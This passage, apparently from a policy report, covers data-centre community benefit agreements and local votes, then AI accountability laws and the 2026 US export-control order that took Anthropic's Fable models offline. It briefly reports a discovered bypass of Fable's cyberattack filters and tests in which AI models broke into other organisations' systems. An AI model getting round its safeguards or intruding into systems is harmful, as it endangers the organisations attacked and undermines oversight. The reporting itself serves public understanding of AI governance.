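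The settlement is a consent judgment, an agreement that a court turns into an order. The developer pays $14 million, of which $8 million goes to local fire services, $4 million to farmland preservation and $2 million to a community fund, according to Planet Detroit (2025). The total is about $6,100 per resident. Noise may not exceed 55 decibels at the property line, and the developer must replace any well that runs dry, according to The Sun Times News' *An inside glimpse at a no win decision for Saline Township leaders*. A separate fund of $5 million to $10 million, which the township will review every five years, will pay for closing the site.

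These terms are stronger than Lancaster's in several ways, though the township had already failed to keep the data centre out. Its attorney, Fred Lucas, told reporters that the choice was between accepting the project and "what could happen to us", according to WEMU's *Saline Township approves consent agreement for rejected data center* (2025). If the township had kept fighting and lost, it might have got the data centre without these conditions.

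One of the residents who disputed the bargain asked the court to let her intervene in the case, but the judge refused in February 2026, WXYZ reported. The developers' lawyer argued that companies and lenders had relied on the settlement and that the developers had already ordered $2 billion of equipment, according to Planet Detroit. That argument grew stronger the longer residents took to organise. The board later voted 5–0 to return the land to farm zoning, which does not stop the project. One trustee asked residents to report suspected breaches to him directly, The Sun Times News reported, so residents are doing some of the monitoring unpaid.

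### Referendums and moratoriums

In June 2026, 86 per cent of those voting in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban on data centres within the city. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it was the first American city to do this by popular vote. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, 66 per cent approved a narrower rule that requires a public vote before the city offers a developer tax incentives. Citizens in both cities hold blocking power themselves and do not need to persuade an official to use it.

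Whether voters can hold a referendum on data centre development depends on timing and state law. Opponents in Frederick County wanted a referendum on 2,614 acres that the county council had opened to data centres. Maryland's Supreme Court blocked it, holding that zoning ordinances are not subject to referendums. The $110 million agreement came afterwards and, according to the Conduit Street report, concerns development the county had already approved.

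On 30 March 2026 the council in Festus, Missouri, approved a $6 billion data centre 6–2, in front of hundreds of opponents. About a week later, voters removed all four incumbents standing for re-election (KCUR, *Voters in a Missouri town ousted every incumbent council member*, 2026). A fifth member resigned. Turnout was more than double the usual level, but the project still went ahead (KCUR, *Missouri residents opposed a data center. Their effort became national news*, 2026).

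The new council members inherited a signed contract. Opponents have sued to undo the contract and the rezoning (KBIA, 2026), and in May they filed petitions to recall the mayor and other council members. Festus voters could remove their representatives faster than citizens could under almost any other arrangement, but doing so did not reverse the decision.

Moratoriums, which pause new permits for a fixed time, let a council avoid this trap. Of the 42 local measures the Federation reviewed, 33 date from 2026 and 14 were moratoriums. New York's governor imposed a statewide moratorium in July. The AI Now Institute points to a bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would pause construction nationally until Congress passes broader AI legislation. Local pauses carry some legal risk. A data centre owner sued Eagan, Minnesota, over its one-year moratorium, claiming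 that the city had no authority to impose it (MPR News, *Lawsuit filed against city of Eagan over one-year data center moratorium*, 2026).

Refusals also give developers reason to offer better terms to nearby communities. In the first three months of 2026, developers cancelled at least 20 projects after local opposition, according to figures Cheuk cites.

Several states now want to make these agreements part of the approval process. In August Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, ordered his environment department to start reviewing a project's permits early only if the developer has agreed to sign one. Bills in Michigan would require one before a local government could approve the zoning. An Illinois bill would have developers negotiate with a coalition of community organisations or an advisory board. The industry's main objection is that a company could spend a year negotiating over a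 project that never goes ahead. This is a fair objection to open-ended talks, and a deadline followed by arbitration would largely meet it, though the arbitrator would hold much of the power. Without arbitration, the developer could stall until the deadline passed.

### After approval

Lancaster had lost most of its leverage by the time it negotiated. Its zoning officer had advised in February 2025 that data centres were a permitted use on both sites, and demolition had started. The city was still planning stricter zoning rules, but the agreement exempted the project from them. Frederick County's draft goes further and treats any later county action that reduces what the developer may build as a breach of contract. A future council elected to restrict data centres could therefore owe damages if it did so.

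The site may also change owners. Lancaster's owners must make any buyer take on their obligations before they sell, and the Middlesex obligations attach to the land. Under the agreements in DeKalb, Illinois, and Marysville, Ohio, the developer can transfer its rights to affiliates or successors without the municipality's approval. A clause that binds the buyer is necessary but may not be enough. Lancaster's draft limits an owner's liability to its interest in the property, so if the owner went bankrupt, lenders might have the first claim on everything the city could pursue.

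Small governments may lack the staff to check compliance and the money to take a very large company to court, according to Columbia Law School. Contracts can reduce this problem at fairly low cost. The Middlesex draft makes the developer pay the township's legal costs if the township has to sue over a missed payment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Empowering Communities through Community Benefit Agreements in AI-Fueled Data Center Development* recommends numerical targets, secured money and independent monitoring. If a contract set a daily fine for excessive noise, the town would have to prove only the breach, not the monetary value of the harm.

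Even with a bigger budget, it would be unclear who speaks for the community. The council represents everyone, but it may want the tax revenue and care less about the neighbours than a coalition would. A coalition, however, represents only those who joined it. The NAACP, the civil rights organisation, argues that the people most affected should lead the negotiations and take part in enforcement. If both the council and a coalition signed, as in Los Angeles, residents could act when their council did not. The developer would then have to satisfy two parties, which is one reason developers prefer to deal with the council alone.

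### A say in the computing

The agreements described here deal with noise, water and money. None lets a community decide which models a data centre trains, which customers it serves or whether it must pause, partly because the signatories do not make those decisions. The companies that would sign Lancaster's agreement own the property. The first building's tenant, the cloud company CoreWeave, is not a party, and its customers are even further removed from the agreement.

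The Sun Times News reported that the developer in Saline agreed not to sell or lease the property to tax-exempt organisations. The clause protects the township's tax revenue, but it would probably also stop a public university from taking over the building for its own computing.

A community could at least ask for computing time. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, Lancaster's $1 million a year would rent about 57 advanced chips around the clock. A large AI data centre holds tens of thousands, so the tenant could easily spare that many, and schools or a local hospital might find them useful. But the city would get only a small share of the computing time and no influence over how the rest is used.

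*To Avoid US-Style AI Backlash, Australian Data Centres Need Collective Sovereignty*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, argues for public stakes in data centres, capacity set aside for public services, and real veto power for affected communities. Local ownership has a precedent in Denmark, which from 2009 to 2020 required wind-farm developers to offer nearby residents the chance to buy at least a fifth of the shares.

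If a data centre's buildings cost $2 billion and lenders supply 80 per cent, the owners' equity is $400 million, and a town could buy 5 per cent of it for $20 million. A 10 per cent annual return would give the town $2 million a year, but it could lose its whole investment in a downturn. With 5 per cent of the votes, it would rarely decide anything. It would also have a conflict of interest, because it would profit from a facility whose noise it was responsible for regulating.

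A veto over new leases would be more useful to the town than the 5 per cent. The landlord chooses the tenant, so a town that could refuse one would have some control over who uses the site and could insist on conditions in the lease. The town would need the veto before the first tenant signed, because a lease like Meta's at Hyperion leaves the landlord little say over the computing.

A standing oversight board would do more for the neighbours. In 2000 three citizens' groups in Montana signed a contract with the company that ran the Stillwater platinum and palladium mines. The company pays for independent experts to advise the groups, joint committees meet regularly, and the groups can take disputes to arbitration. The contract has remained in force through changes in the mines' ownership. A data centre board set up on similar terms could test noise every month instead of every two years,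 and residents could elect and replace its members.

The Montana groups watch over the rivers near the mines but do not decide who buys the metal. A data centre board would face the same limit unless the tenant signed as well. A tenant might agree to tell the board what kinds of customers it serves, or to notify it before a very large training run, but the board would still need an explicit right to stop the run. A company with a choice of sites would probably refuse to give a single town that right.

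## Accountability laws and government orders

A state can direct an AI company without owning any of it, either by passing a law that covers every company of a certain kind or by sending an order to a single company. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on the largest models. The US government has relied more on orders, and in June 2026 one order took Anthropic's newest models offline worldwide within hours.

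### Three laws on large models

The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Developers must keep technical documentation, give the firms that build on their models the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The law presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a threshold that also appears in the Wealth Fund Act. The developer of such a model must also test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents.

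The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, test models, require changes and impose fines (WSGR, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). A Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

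California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and a report on each new model. Every three months, they must send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from models they use only internally. The law penalises a company for breaking its own framework but does not set a safety standard. A company may change its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

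New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments that the governor negotiated brought it close to California's law, and it also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee the companies.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to report a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours |
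| Who enforces it | European Commission | State attorney general | State attorney general |
| Largest fine | 3 per cent of worldwide yearly revenue, or €15 million if higher | $1 million a violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| How long Anthropic takes to earn that sum | 11 days | 8 minutes | 23 minutes |

The last row uses Anthropic's revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $128,000 a minute. It overstates the EU figure somewhat, because that fine is based on revenue from the previous year, when Anthropic was much smaller. For Alphabet, the EU maximum would exceed €9 billion, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* A prosecutor in California could count several violations, and a company preparing to sell shares would dislike the publicity. But the fine itself would matter little to a laboratory that expected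 to gain a month's lead over its rivals by skipping a required report.

### What enforcement has found so far

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, counts more than 30 recipients but dates the requests to 1 September.

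In October the Commission disclosed that it had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about tests in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI must remain under human direction* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market.

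Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's incident from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. California's law might not have worked better, because most of the incidents it requires companies to report involve death, injury or a catastrophe, and these break-ins seem to have caused none.

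In the best-known complaint under SB 53, the watchdog group the Midas Project alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards promised in the company's own framework. OpenAI, which wrote the framework and so had the first say on its meaning, replied that it required those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods, and that its wording was ambiguous. No penalty seems to have followed.

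### Washington's attempts to override the states

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money.

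An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The task force has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. The Supreme Court made one of the obvious arguments harder to win in 2023, when it let California set welfare standards for pork from other states. The White House therefore asked Congress in March 2026 to pass a statute overriding state rules on AI development. Congress does not appear to have done so, and any bill still pending will lapse when the current Congress ends.

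Some members of Congress want federal duties instead. In September, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a permanent AI Safety Board, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills. A year-long violation would cost up to about $91 million, far more than under either state law, but Anthropic would earn that in about twelve hours.

If Congress overrode the state laws and put nothing in their place, the largest companies would still have to report to the European Union, because they sell their models there. American voters would then depend on European officials for some of the oversight of American companies, and those officials could not share everything they learned.

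### How Fable went offline

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5, for general use, had filters to stop it from helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went to a few trusted partners. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection.

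Two days later, Amazon called administration officials to say that its researchers had found a way around Fable's filters. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and rents it computing capacity. At least five other companies called too. On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to an Anthropic source, they gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic refused, and the Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m.

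The letter barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model, whether they were in the United States or abroad. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality as they logged in, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

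Commerce relied on export control law, which lets it impose a licence requirement on a company immediately by letter, without publishing a rule or asking for comments. It had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal framework at least plausible on its face, but notes that the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to a model.

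Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes the order's legal basis look weaker. The main regulation that Commerce cited deals with military intelligence users in listed countries such as Russia and China, but the order covered citizens of every foreign country. Commerce could treat an employee's access to the model weights as an export because the weights are the technology, but customers get answers to their questions without seeing the weights. In January, the House had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

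The two sides also disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said it could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had put its product ahead of safety. Anthropic said the technique found minor flaws that other companies' public models could also find. It showed Amazon's report to the security expert Katie Moussouris, who thought the government's response was disproportionate. Anthropic had a clear interest in describing the flaws as minor, but other laboratories could check its claim, whereas Commerce published no evidence.

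There is a better argument for the order than Sacks's. An administration official told Axios that no other model had reached Mythos's level. If so, a wider bypass would have given attackers abilities they could not get elsewhere, and the government might reasonably have wanted stronger filters before anyone found one. But that would justify a general rule for models at that level, which the administration had declined to make. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an order creating a voluntary framework for developers to let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before release.

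### How the order ended

Members of Congress from both parties wrote to Commerce on 18 June to ask for the order's legal basis, according to the website Tech Jacks Solutions. On 23 June the company Legion Legaltech sued the government, arguing among other things that a model's answers are informational material, which another export statute exempts. No court had ruled on the order when Commerce lifted it.

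Anthropic negotiated instead. It trained a new filter that, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. On 26 June Commerce let a group of American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models and report malicious activity. It also promised the government early access to its most capable models, along with staff and computing capacity for testing them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

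The order influenced companies that were not subject to it. In the same month, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers because the government had asked it to, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). One person familiar with the events called the result a "de-facto licensing regime". As with the golden share in U.S. Steel, the government needed to use its power less often once companies believed it would.

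### The Pentagon and the two restrictions

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began earlier, over how the military could use the company's model, Claude. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to require that AI suppliers allow any lawful use. He met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave him three days to agree, according to the court's account in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused on 26 February.

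The next day Trump used social media to tell every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk. The lawyers Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) noted in *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"* that neither cited any legal authority. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March under two statutes. Challenges under the two statutes go to different courts, so Anthropic had to sue twice.

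In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's views. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that one of her reasons was that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic afterwards, which did not fit a real fear of sabotage. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on the company and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with it.

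On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The statute covers a supplier that might "manipulate" a system to deny or disrupt its operation. Anthropic argued that Congress had spies and saboteurs in mind. The majority held that a supplier's motive does not matter, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade group. Judge Karen Henderson objected that a supplier could then become a security risk simply by enforcing its contract terms.

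The majority accepted Hegseth's point that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during a military operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). That is a good reason not to buy the model for such operations, but a weaker reason to try to stop contractors from using it in unrelated work. The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems, and Judge Lin's ruling removed the wider bans.

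On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Since 2018 the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases, and Morse thinks it will probably agree to rehear this one (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

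Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, though the company has kept both restrictions. The Pentagon could punish Anthropic and stop buying from it, but could not make it sell on different terms. The Commerce Department got more from Anthropic in 18 days because its order stopped the company from serving anyone.

### What citizens could do

Hegseth's position has some democratic legitimacy. Voters elected the president who appointed him, while nobody outside Anthropic chose the people who decided that the military could not use Claude for certain things. But he was not carrying out a decision by Congress on autonomous weapons or AI surveillance. Whether or not citizens wanted limits on these uses, they had to hope that a private company would make the choice they preferred.

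Citizens had even less part in the Fable order. The Commerce Department sent its letter in secret, and the public could read it only because Bloomberg published it four days later. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. The officials who switched it off answer to a president who cannot run again, and users outside the United States have no vote there. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch". The executive branch controlled this decision, and the company's willingness to negotiate shaped the rest.

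Citizens have somewhat more influence over the three laws. California and New York elect their attorneys general, so voters can remove the official who decides whether to prosecute. Anyone in California can report a safety incident to the emergency office, but neither state lets ordinary residents sue a company for breaking the law's safety rules. California has also barred its cities and counties from adding their own rules on catastrophic risks from these models.

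In the EU, anyone can file a complaint about a developer with the AI Office, and people who work with AI companies have a confidential channel, according to 高. The Office does not have to act on a complaint. The European Parliament can dismiss the Commission with two-thirds of the votes cast, but it must dismiss all the commissioners at once, so it is very unlikely to do so over one model.

### Regulators and owners compared

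Matt Bruenig of the People's Policy Project argues that an owner can act faster and more precisely than a regulator. He is right that legislation is slow. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not fine a model developer until August 2026. But a government that already has a suitable statute can move faster than almost any shareholder. In the shutdown that Bruenig himself mentions, users lost Fable about nine hours after the first demand to remove it. A Fund with half of Anthropic's votes could not have forced the company to remove Fable, because a tied board leaves the existing plan in place.

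His case is stronger on precision. Commerce was worried about one way around one set of filters, but it used an export statute, so it wrote an order based on nationality that shut out ordinary customers. Directors could have told the managers to fix the filter and keep the service running. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of a standard process for testing models and of proportionate remedies. A statute could provide both. The AI Act already lets the Commission require a particular safeguard, so precision depends on how legislators write the power as well as on who holds it.

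Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun drafting a scale that would score a bypass on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. A law could set in advance which scores justify a warning, a repair deadline or a suspension. It should not leave the scoring to the companies. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would have scored low on the first measure, but the government disagreed.

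Directors appointed by an owner see board papers that outsiders do not, though they usually have to keep them confidential. A regulator sees less of each company but can compare dozens of them. In June the government learned of the bypass from Amazon rather than from a director or regulator. Amazon's shares in Anthropic normally carry no votes, but its researchers had tested the model. Federal testers had also examined Fable's filters before the launch, so officials had access to the model, but they had no agreed way to judge what they found.

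The main reply to Bruenig is that rules bind every company, whether or not the state owns part of it, and that companies can contest them in court. General laws such as the AI Act can apply this broadly. The AI Act covers a Chinese developer that sells in Europe, which the Wealth Fund Act would probably not reach. It can also impose the same safety test on every laboratory, while the Wealth Fund Act's ban on coordinating competitors might stop the Fund from doing so. The Fable order, however, stopped only one company while its rivals kept selling.

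A company's right to go to court also varies. California's attorney general has to sue to collect a fine, and a company can challenge an EU fine in the EU's courts. But Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the usual judicial review, so a company can argue only that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers. Courts are also slow to reach final decisions. Judge Lin temporarily blocked the measures against Anthropic within weeks of the designation, but her final judgment took almost six months. A laboratory competing with others would probably settle long before that if it did not win a temporary order.

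The lawsuits were slow, but they made the Pentagon give its reasons. Two courts examined those reasons and published long opinions that show where they disagree. A public fund's directors would rarely face this kind of review, because courts defer to boards and the Wealth Fund Act would bar challenges to directors who pursue its goals. The directors could stop a product at a private meeting without explaining why.

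Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that the Fable episode should make AI companies prefer public ownership under a statute, which would be more predictable than dealing with the White House case by case. The Wealth Fund Act would make the Fund's conduct more predictable, but it would leave export controls and the Pentagon's purchasing powers unchanged. Public directors on an AI company's board would create a conflict of interest, because the state would own a company it regulates. The Commerce Department could still send that company an unexpected export-control letter.
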